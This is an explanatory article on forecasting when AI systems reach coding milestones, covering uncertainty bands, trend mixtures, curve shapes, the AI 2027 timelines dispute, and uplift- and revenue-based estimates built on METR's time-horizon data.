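A forecaster can estimate the uncertainty band without a formula by randomly changing the data many times and recalculating the date each time. Kwa and colleagues did this with 10,000 random perturbations for each source of noise they considered. They resampled the tasks, the models' attempts and the models in the fit. They also varied the weighting of the tasks and a setting of the curve fit, and multiplied the times people took on the tasks by random factors based on how much those times differed between people.

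Kwa and colleagues explain that the two-year interval is fairly narrow because growth much slower than one doubling every eight months is unlikely given their data.

The perturbations don't cover a change in the trend or the possibility that success on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to real work. Kwa and colleagues state that these two omissions account for most of their uncertainty. If "most" means more than half of the variance, the full 80% interval would be at least 1.4 times as wide, or nearly three years. This calculation assumes a symmetric band, but the possibility of a plateau would make the band asymmetric.

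Other published bands leave out more of the uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding tools, also uses 10,000 resamplings to date several thresholds, from an eight-hour workday to a 2,000-hour working year. It resamples only the models, so its bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks, as the paper notes, and a narrower band from this method would not be evidence of a better forecast.

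### Mixing several trends

A forecaster can include possible changes of trend by giving each hypothesis a weight and averaging their probabilities:

$$P(t) = w_1P_1(t) + w_2P_2(t) + \dots + w_nP_n(t)$$

The weights add up to 1, and a hypothesis in which the threshold is never reached contributes zero at every date.

Suppose a forecaster gives the since-2023 rate a weight of 50% and the since-2024 and since-2019 rates 25% each. The other inputs stay as they were in the first example, with temporary scatter. The table gives the waits in years from the release of Opus 4.5.

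| Hypothesis | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| since-2024 rate | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| since-2023 rate | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| since-2019 rate | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| mixture, 25/50/25 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| the same mixture, with 10% moved to a plateau | 1.2 | 1.9 | none |

The mixture has almost the same median as the since-2023 rate alone, but its 80% band is 21 months wide instead of 11. Averaging the three rates into one line would lose this extra width. Taking the weighted average of the three 90th percentiles would also give too early a date, 2.5 years instead of the mixture's 2.9, because nearly all the late outcomes come from the slowest trend.

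Moving 10% of the weight to a plateau below the threshold delays the median by only about a month, but the forecast no longer has a 90th percentile, because the probability of crossing approaches 90% without ever reaching it. If the forecaster instead reports a band that assumes the threshold will be crossed, they should state that assumption and the 10% chance that it is wrong.

A forecaster can also mix hypotheses about the shape of the curve. In the re-analysis of METR's data, steady exponential growth gives an average date of September 2028 for a one-month horizon (95% interval March 2028 to May 2029), while an accelerating curve gives November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028). Both dates are later than the ones above, probably because the analysis counts all 730 hours of a calendar month. The averages are ten months apart for one month of work and 31 months apart for 125 years, so the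 weights on the two curves matter more for distant thresholds. Since the curves fit the past about equally well, the weights depend mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs about which shape is right.

Weighting hypotheses can also count the same uncertainty twice. If the standard deviation of 0.4 on the since-2023 rate already allows for the true rate being closer to the since-2019 figure, adding the since-2019 rate as a separate hypothesis makes the band too wide. The error within each hypothesis should cover only the uncertainty that would remain if that hypothesis were true.

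## Choosing the shape of the curve

Most of the calculations so far extend a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Other curves fit the same results but can give very different dates for a distant threshold.

### Four candidate curves

Let $y(t)$ be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon and $y_0$ its value on the starting date. The straight line used so far, with doubling time $T$, is then:

$$y(t) = y_0 + \frac{t}{T}$$

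A line that bends once has doubling time $T_1$ up to a date $t_b$ and $T_2$ after it:

$$y(t) = y_0 + \frac{t_b}{T_1} + \frac{t-t_b}{T_2} \qquad (t > t_b)$$

The simplest accelerating curve adds a squared term with a positive coefficient $c$:

$$y(t) = y_0 + \frac{t}{T} + c\,t^2$$

This curve steepens forever but has a finite value on every date. A more extreme version makes each doubling take a fixed fraction $d$ of the time of the one before. The first $n$ doublings then take

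$$T + Td + Td^2 + \dots + Td^{\,n-1} = T\,\frac{1-d^n}{1-d}$$

If $d$ is less than 1, this total never exceeds $T/(1-d)$, however large $n$ is. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, so the horizon reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

A saturating curve levels off at a ceiling $y_{\max}$:

$$y(t) = y_{\max} - \log_2\!\left(1 + 2^{-(t-t_m)/T}\right)$$

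Long before the date $t_m$, the curve is almost exactly a straight line on a log scale, with doubling time $T$. At $t_m$ the horizon is half its ceiling, and after that the curve flattens.

| Shape | What could cause it |
|---|---|
| Straight | The inputs to AI research grow at steady rates, and each doubling needs the same multiple of them |
| Bent once | Developers adopt a new training method, or budgets start to grow at a different rate |
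| Accelerating | AI speeds up AI research, or each further doubling requires fewer new skills |
| Saturating | Computing power, data or money runs short, or the current methods reach their limit |

Growth can be superexponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth is superexponential whenever a quantity's rate of growth rises more than in proportion to the quantity. If $A$ grows at the rate $A \ln A$, for example, it outpaces every exponential but stays finite, while at the rate $A^2$ it reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper then adds a delay for each round of feedback, in which better AI helps build still better AI. With this delay, infinity is much harder to reach, because the rounds must shrink towards zero duration quickly enough. Near the border between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches infinity,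 a forecaster can hardly tell from measurements which kind is under way.

### A reanalysis of METR's data

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested four shapes on METR's January 2026 results: linear, quadratic, saturating, and a power law that can bend either way. The reanalysis fits task difficulties, AI models' abilities, and the curve together, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and then draws a line through them. It uses an item response model, a tool from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes humans, plus a random component because some one-hour tasks are much harder than others. An AI model's ability depends on its release date,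 following one of the four curves.

The analyst compared the fits with a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a fit predicts an observation left out of it. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which the analyst treats as a tie, and the predicted success rates were almost equally accurate, but the forecasts differed widely. The table gives the dates when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of 125 years.

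| Curve | Average date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never crosses | none |

The linear and quadratic intervals overlap by only about nine months. The analyst warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the method treats METR's human completion times as exact.

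The analyst also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity. The estimated date of the singularity barely moved from the analyst's prior assumption, so the data contained practically no information about that date. The fitted power law accelerated rather than slowed, but this is only weak evidence against a plateau because the saturating curve fitted just as well.

One of METR's researchers objected that the reanalysis left out models from before 2024, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating one would best fit the whole record since 2019. When the analyst added the older models, the four curves' scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. But the longer record has a visible kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve follows well. A line that bends once might fit better, but the analyst did not test one on the full record because each fit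 takes a long time to run.

An error in the level of the horizons also shifts the forecast date less on an accelerating curve than on a straight line, because later doublings take less time. At 80% success, the reanalysis gives much shorter horizons for a randomly chosen task of a given length than for a task of average difficulty, because the hardest tasks pull the success rate down. METR's researchers dispute the size of this gap, and a statistician who works with METR found longer 80% horizons than METR's own with a similar method. In the reanalysis, switching from average tasks to random ones delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 20 months on the straight line but by only 11 on the quadratic.

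### Why a good fit cannot settle the choice

Two curves can fit past results about equally well and still give very different forecasts. Suppose the horizon follows a quadratic curve with $c = 0.3$, so that its growth rate, in doublings per year, rises by 0.6 each year. Over a window of 2.7 years, roughly the time from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the best-fitting straight line stays within 0.36 doublings of that curve. Individual models scatter by about 0.4 doublings in the earlier example, so a dozen results would show the bend only faintly. Five years after the window ends, the curve is about 12 doublings above the line, a factor of almost 4,000.

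Testing models on more tasks would not help much in choosing the shape of the trend. Thousands of attempts make the estimate of each model's horizon more precise, but the shape of the trend depends on how many models there are and how many years they span. An analyst can test a curve for how a model's success falls with task length by hiding some attempts, fitting the curve to the rest and checking its predictions against the hidden ones. Fithian compared such curves this way, and giving all models the same slope beat METR's original method on all but one of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Analysts can't test a trend's forecast for 2030 this way, because there are no results from that year yet.

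Extending a trend can give a wrong forecast even when the record is very long. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO$_2$ Emissions* (2025) fits world population from 10,000 BCE to 1700 CE with a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The curve fits well. A logistic curve, the standard S-curve for populations, would have been wrong because growth was speeding up rather than slowing. After 1700 the population grew much faster than the fitted curve, and later, as the paper's title indicates, the hyperbolic growth ended. A forecaster in 1700 could not have found either change in the data.

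A forecaster therefore has to choose the curve's shape partly from theory. The best-known argument is about what happens to a time horizon when AI outperforms people at everything.

### The argument from infinite horizons

If developers eventually build an AI that outperforms people on coding tasks of every length, no task will be long enough to bring its success rate down to 50%, so its horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so the trend would have to become steeper than an exponential at some point before then. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses an accelerating trend mainly for this reason.

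*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that a system with an infinite horizon only has to match people on whatever they can do, given time and computing power in proportion. On this definition, the system does not have to solve every conceivable problem, so the idea that it could do infinitely long tasks is less absurd than it may seem.

A more serious difficulty is that METR counts the share of tasks a model completes, not whether it beats a person. If even an excellent system fails slightly more often as tasks get longer, its success rate may eventually fall below the required level, and its horizon stays finite. The group tested this with a thought experiment about human coders working 100 times faster than normal. If they can make 100 independent attempts at a task and recognise a success, their chance of succeeding at least once is

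$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

where $p$ is the chance for one attempt. This exceeds 80% whenever $p$ is above about 1.6%. Extremely fast coders would then have an infinite 80% horizon even if single attempts usually failed. The condition about recognising success is important, though. A flawed program can pass every check that its author thinks of, and for a project lasting years there may be no quick way to find out whether it worked.

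A second argument for acceleration concerns skills. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that people complete long projects by splitting them into smaller ones, noticing mistakes and revising the plan, and that they use these same skills at every scale. Going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks should therefore require more new skills than going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, though both are increases of roughly 100,000 times. The pseudonymous critic titotal, a computational physicist, doubts this. Many more worked examples exist for short tasks than for long ones, and an amateur following tutorials might manage a week's job but not a year's. A person on a very long project also keeps learning, which for an AI might mean training a new model.

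Even if both arguments are right, they do not establish when growth will accelerate. The horizon could grow exponentially until shortly before AI surpasses people and then rise sharply, or it could already be accelerating. The group considers a late, sudden change possible but less likely than a gradual one. Eli Lifland, its main forecaster, expects substantial acceleration to begin when horizons reach weeks or months, based on his experience of coding projects. The best measured horizons are still shorter than that, so past results provide little evidence about whether he is right.

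Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, argued in December 2025 against reading the faster growth since 2024 as the start of the acceleration. Scores on other benchmarks had also sped up, though the theory gives no reason for them to, and the scale-up of reinforcement learning could explain both. He still thought it possible that the acceleration was beginning.

The theory makes a prediction that forecasters could test. The group expects the horizon to accelerate because the horizon compares AI with people, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should keep rising in a straight line for a given growth in inputs. If so, each successive doubling of the horizon should take fewer ECI points, falling below the roughly five that Naam estimates. Testing this requires reliable measurements of long horizons, which METR's current tasks cannot provide. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also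 notes that horizons can go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing the same, which limits what an infinite horizon would mean.

### One parameter, two decades of difference

The AI Futures Model expresses the strength of the acceleration as a single number, the doubling difficulty growth factor ($d$ in the formula above). Growth is exponential when $d$ is 1. Each doubling is easier than the last when $d$ is below 1, and harder when it is above 1.

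The table shows the effect on the worked example, starting from Claude Opus 4.5 with a first doubling of 130.8 days. The 125 years are working years of 2,000 hours each.

| $d$ | 167 hours | 125 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | May 2027 | October 2028 | June 2029 |
| 0.92 | June 2027 | February 2029 | May 2030 |
| 1.00 | September 2027 | June 2031 | never |
| 1.08 | December 2027 | March 2036 | never |

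The four dates for the threshold of a working month lie within about seven months of each other, which is less than the uncertainty from the slope alone, but the dates for the 125-year threshold span more than seven years.

The AI Futures Model forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Some of the model's users assume that an automated coder requires a horizon of many years. In the list of cautions mentioned earlier, Thomas Kwa of METR says that changing $d$ can move the forecast arrival date between 2028 and 2050. He adds that there is little data on how strongly future growth will accelerate.

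The model's calculation is more complicated than the table because it counts doublings against effective compute, the computing power needed to train an equally good model with the methods of a reference year. Better methods therefore count as additional computing power. If AI assistance speeds up research, effective compute grows faster, and the horizon can accelerate in calendar time even when $d$ is 1.

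The group's central estimate for $d$ is 0.92. Much lower values, such as 0.7, fit past results poorly and seemed too aggressive to the group. Lifland also guessed how hard successive doublings would be, without first calculating what his guesses implied for $d$. Judging by these guesses, the formula makes growth accelerate too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He tried other formulas but found none that was as simple and matched his guesses better. The value of 0.92 is therefore largely a judgement, and a forecast for a distant threshold should give a range of dates for different values of $d$.

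The current growth rate can affect a forecast almost as much as the shape of the curve, so forecasters who debate only the shape can miss a large source of disagreement. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the accelerating trend with an exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Keeping the exponential but using the recent doubling time of about four months brought the date forward to 2030.

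### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

An earlier version of the model accompanied AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies develop superhuman coders in March 2027. That version gave about 45% weight to an accelerating trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the model, and the AI Futures Project published its full response late that year.

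One objection was that the time until the horizon becomes infinite, $T/(1-d)$, does not depend on the current horizon. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and $d$ is 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The group replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve, and its horizon would take longer to become infinite.

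This is a good answer if AI really is weaker, but it does not cover an error in METR's scale. If all the measured horizons were eight times too long, the observed doubling time would be the same, and the formula would still have the horizon reach infinity in 45 months. The date depends only on $d$ and the doubling time, and METR can measure only the doubling time. Raising $d$ from 0.9 to 0.95 would double the wait to 90 months, yet titotal found that the original model fixed $d$ at 0.9 in every accelerating simulation.

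Another objection was that the model fit the past poorly. When titotal ran it backwards, the accelerating curve missed METR's earlier results, and the model implied that AI tools had once made research slower than having no AI. The group traced much of the problem to a mistake in how its code estimated the speed-up from AI assistance. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code set the speed-up at about 3.1 times, when Lifland had intended 1.9. Correcting this moved the median date nine months later. The accelerating curve then matched the past much better, while the exponential matched the earliest results worse. The accelerating curve's improved match is weak support for it because the match depends on a correction made afterwards. The group also concedes that the match was partly luck, since it had not checked the model against past results before publishing.

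The critique also showed that many curves fit the data. For example, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's results, and they matched almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The group agreed, and said it had relied on the theoretical arguments rather than on the recent data. It also said it should have given acceleration more weight than 45%, even though its corrected model gave later dates overall.

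The group had also published a graph with a smooth accelerating curve running through METR's results, and its members cited new models' results near the curve as mild support for their forecast. But the curve was a simplified illustration, not output from the forecasting model, and it mistakenly made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. The group apologised but argued that the mistake had made its case look weaker, because the real model's central path was lower in 2025 and the new results would have exceeded it by more. However, high results in one year are mostly evidence of a short doubling time, as the group acknowledges, and an exponential with the same doubling time would also have predicted them.

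### Why the ceiling of an S-curve stays hidden

Most technologies eventually stop improving exponentially, so a forecaster has good reason to expect a saturating curve in the long run, but early data do not show how high its ceiling is.

Suppose a horizon starts at 0.1 hours and initially quadruples every year. The table compares growth with no ceiling to S-curves with ceilings of 100 and 10,000 hours.

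| Year | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| 5 | 51 | 101 | 102 |
| 6 | 80 | 393 | 410 |

After three years, a ceiling of 100 hours has lowered the horizon by only 6%, or about 0.09 doublings. After four years the gap is a third of a doubling, which is still within the normal scatter between models. The gap becomes obvious only in year 5, when the horizon has reached half of its ceiling. The higher ceiling has no visible effect anywhere in the table. A low, nearby ceiling and a high, distant one produce the same early growth, so forecasters cannot use early data to estimate the height of the ceiling separately from the date of the slowdown.

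Forecasters who fit a curve with a ceiling often have to assume where the ceiling is. AI 2027 fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, and set the ceiling by judgement at 2.0, give or take 0.25. It reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date when AI would match the best human score, 1.5, by about half a year. titotal pointed out that the assumption matters far more than that suggests, because with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never reach the human score. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it was barely above the scores that AI had already achieved. Both the assumed and the estimated ceiling gave a precise date without good evidence for it.

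### What the inputs can add

Evidence on inputs can help because it doesn't come from the curve. If developers know that chip production, electricity or investment cannot keep growing at the current rate, a forecaster can predict a slowdown before it appears in the test results. AI Futures Project assumed in 2025 that growth in computing power would slow in 2029. Suppose growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in computing power, and both growth rates halve at the start of 2029. In the worked example, the working-month crossing would stay in September 2027, but the crossing for 125 working years would move from June 2031 to November 2033. The line would bend once and keep rising, and it would plateau only if inputs stopped growing or further inputs stopped helping.

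Money roughly limits how long the inputs can grow. In December 2025, AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about \$20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach \$100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to the size of the world economy. Either AI will have transformed the economy by then or revenue growth will have slowed. If budgets depend on revenue, a forecaster who extends the current growth in spending into the mid-2030s is assuming that AI will have transformed the economy.

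Training data is harder to include in a forecast. The AI Futures Model implicitly assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on methods. Lifland's own forecast is later than the model's, partly because he thinks useful data might run short, especially if data generated by AI cannot fully replace data from people. Long tasks are a particular concern, since each example takes more time and money to create and check.

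None of these inputs determines the shape alone. Better methods can compensate for slower growth in computing power, but finding them requires experiments, which also use computing power. AI assistance could speed up the search for better methods while budgets flatten, and the two effects might cancel out for years, so that the trend looks straight. In that case, measurements of spending, computing power and research speed would show a coming change before the horizons did.

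## From a score on a test to an event in the world

A fitted trend gives a date for reaching a score, such as a horizon of 167 hours, but readers usually want a date for an event, such as an AI company no longer needing human programmers. So the forecaster has to decide which score the event requires, and no past data can settle that because the event has never happened.

For example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say the AI Futures Project's automated coder milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its programmers than stop using AI to write code. They say it is unclear which time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon does.

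Doubt about the required score widens the band around the date. If $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the threshold, in doublings, the earlier formula gains one more variance:

$$P(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{rt - D}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 t^2 + \sigma_D^2}}\right)$$

A forecaster might think the event needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, but wouldn't be surprised if the right figure were four times higher or lower. That makes $\sigma_D$ equal to 2. With the other inputs from the earlier example, including this doubt leaves the median at December 2028 but widens the 80% band from 16 months (May 2028 to September 2029) to 27 months (December 2027 to March 2030). Measuring more models would not reduce the added width, because it comes from doubt about which horizon the event needs.

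Even a system's developer can find it hard to say whether an event has happened. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This is consistent with the announcement because OpenAI's definition doesn't set a success rate or limit how much people can help.

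### How the required reliability moves the date

When METR tested GPT-5 in August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter, or 2.45 doublings. At the doubling rate since 2023, the 80% horizon would therefore reach any given length about ten and a half months after the 50% horizon did.

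METR's success curve gives the corresponding gap for any success rate $p$:

$$h_p = h_{50}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

GPT-5's two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.81. The table applies that value to the working-month example, which starts from Claude Opus 4.5.

| Required success rate | Horizon relative to the 50% horizon | Date of reaching 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | the same | early September 2027 |
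| 80% | 5.5 times shorter | late July 2028 |
| 90% | 15 times shorter | late January 2029 |
| 98% | about 120 times shorter | February 2030 |

The last two rows are rough because they extend the curve to success rates at which METR publishes no horizons. Even the 80% horizon is not a fully separate measurement, because METR fits a curve with only two parameters to all of a model's results. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at easy ones.

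Which row applies depends on how easily someone can check the work. If a programmer can run a test and throw away the failures, a 50% success rate may be enough. If mistakes are serious and hard to spot, the rate needs to be closer to 98%. A longer horizon also doesn't reduce human work proportionally, because an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, making each intervention take longer.

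### Why automatic scoring may flatter the models

METR needs tasks that a program can score, but such tasks can also serve as reinforcement learning exercises, which AI companies use heavily to train their models. One of the original METR paper's main authors concludes that to keep scores from overstating real-world ability, test developers would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' exercises, which is hard. Test developers also tend to choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which may favour work that is about to become easy for them.

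Messy work differs from METR's tasks in ways that matter more as projects get longer. The tasks are self-contained and include no back-and-forth with a person, while most jobs that take people months involve colleagues. If an AI reached a three-year horizon on these tasks, it would still be unclear whether it could replace an employee who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or do the whole project alone.

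The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a follow-up study, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the rate since 2023, if both horizons grow equally fast. Human time also doesn't always predict how difficult a task is for models. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, a job's price should roughly reflect the hours of work. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and the METR author doesn't know why.

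### When a long project is many short ones

The mapping could also fail in the opposite direction, with AI taking over large projects well before its measured horizon reaches their length. Cotra argues that horizons of many weeks may stop meaning much, because longer human projects are easier to divide into smaller tasks.

A one-hour task such as debugging a failing test is almost impossible to split between people, because each step depends on everything the programmer has just seen. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but they keep affecting each other, so one person is probably fastest. A month-long project benefits from a written design and a list of separate jobs, and a team would finish it sooner than one person. Projects that take years of labour almost always consist of smaller milestones. Cotra suspects that very few year-long tasks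 are as hard to divide as fixing a bug, though a mathematician's year spent on one hard conjecture may be an exception.

In the extreme case, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Some copies would divide up the project, others would do the pieces, and they would keep good records in place of a shared memory.

Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a large project rely on an understanding of the whole that a list of jobs can't capture, and dividing a six-month project into jobs that don't require that understanding might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so she thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

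If she is right about those projects, the threshold for an automated coder could be much closer than forecasters assume. If the trend since 2023 continues, the 50% horizon will reach 80 hours in April 2027. If "consistently" means 80% success, the date is March 2028. For a forecaster who thinks an automated coder requires a horizon of 125 working years, the same trend gives June 2031, even at 50% success.

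Divisibility also makes very long horizons hard to define. METR already counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, and by the same logic it should count a year-long project that splits into separate weeks as a one-week task. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Projects that a team can divide among its members would then count as shorter, while the mathematician's conjecture would still count as about a year.

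### Uplift as the indicator

Forecasters can avoid having to decide what time horizon an AI would need to replace a programmer by extending the trend of a measure closer to that event. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had made a similar case in February, arguing that even rough estimates of uplift can give much tighter intervals than the time horizon.

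An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus one. The simple version of the model assumes that this gain, $u-1$, doubles in a fixed time $T$. If the uplift is $u_0$ today and an automated coder corresponds to $u^*$, the wait is

$$T\cdot\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$ doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

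All three inputs depend heavily on judgement. For the present uplift, Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is his own compromise between several estimates. He treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, since it is the bottom of the range of 1.04 to 1.2 that METR found in a trial with software developers. METR believes the trial understated the effect, because some developers who expected AI to help them refused to take part or kept suitable work out of the study. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures the speed-up well. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave much higher answers, with a geometric mean of 4. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, and coding should be the part of that labour that AI speeds up most.

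The doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, so the gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. The later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who both felt uplift was growing more slowly.

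The two surveys are not directly comparable. The AI Futures Project discloses in a footnote that the figure of 1.25 is a median among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the figure of 4 is a geometric mean. Subtracting one from each figure to get the gain also magnifies errors in low values. If the earlier uplift was really 1.5, the gain grew only from 0.5 to 3, which is 2.6 doublings rather than 3.6. Lifland and colleagues reply that employees' exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time unless it had increased significantly, but a change in who answers or in the kind of average could have the same effect as such an increase.

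No direct evidence supports the threshold of 20. The group's full model gives 32 in its median case, and the group lowered this figure because the model leaves out the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people do. The definition of an automated coder doesn't determine the number either, because it only requires AI working alone to be worth more than engineers working without AI. That might happen at a much lower uplift if no kind of task held AI back.

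The table changes one input at a time. The threshold of 10 is illustrative, and the other values come from the evidence above.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| uplift today is 1.2 | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| uplift today is 4 | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| threshold is 32 | 4.95 | September 2028 |
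| threshold is 10 | 3.17 | December 2027 |

The choice of threshold matters much less for an uplift forecast than for a time horizon forecast. Raising the uplift threshold from 10 to 32 delays the date by nine months, whereas raising the horizon threshold from a working month to 125 working years delays it by almost four years. But we have a worse measurement of today's uplift than of today's time horizon. Nobody knows today's uplift to within a factor of two, and this uncertainty alone moves the date by about 20 months.

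OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November update to its September report, gives a rough check on the current uplift. It describes a survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60% of the team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, an uplift of about 1.7. This matches Greenblatt's estimate, though the answers were hypothetical and a team could presumably let its least productive members go first. On the same scale, keeping an automated coder would be worth losing every software engineer.

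Even a large coding uplift need not speed up research by the same factor. METR (2026), in a note on researcher uplift, uses a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs, here code ($q_n$) and everything else ($q_o$):

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\,q_o^{1-\beta}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the share of working time that goes to coding. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes only coding 20 times faster, research output rises by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. To predict when research will accelerate greatly, a forecaster therefore needs another mapping, from the arrival of the automated coder to that acceleration.

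### What agreement between three methods is worth

The AI Futures Project also uses revenue to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. It fits the leading AI company's annualised revenue as an exponential function of the ECI, and guesses how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The group estimates that the ECI is now rising by 15 points a year, which implies that revenue will grow tenfold each year. But the group expects a slowdown, so it uses five- to sevenfold annual growth instead.

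With Kokotajlo's inputs, horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs before the group calculated the results, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident in his forecast. The agreement is some evidence for the forecast, because revenue comes from customers' payments and so can't share the faults of METR's tasks or of staff surveys, and because his three thresholds could easily have implied very different levels of capability.

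But the methods are not independent, because all three convert their indicator into the same measure of capability (the ECI, or the effective compute that the group ties to it) and use the same model to forecast its growth. If chip supply slows that growth unexpectedly, all three dates will be too early. The group concedes that a wish to confirm existing views may have influenced the inputs it chose, and Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his inputs.

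Averaging dates from several methods reduces uncertainty less when the methods share errors. Suppose each of three methods gives a date with a standard deviation of 12 months. If the errors were independent, the average of the three dates would have a standard deviation of about 7 months. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.7, it would be almost 11 months, so the second and third methods would add little.

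Forecasters differ more than the agreement between methods suggests. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's overall median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070, partly because he allows for possible mistakes in the model. A newer update from the group, which followed METR's study of Anthropic, gives shorter timelines. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

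### Naam's criticism and OpenAI's own tasks

OpenAI has published success rates for agents on tasks its researchers actually gave them. For its September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. According to the November report, which used an updated method, success rates rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

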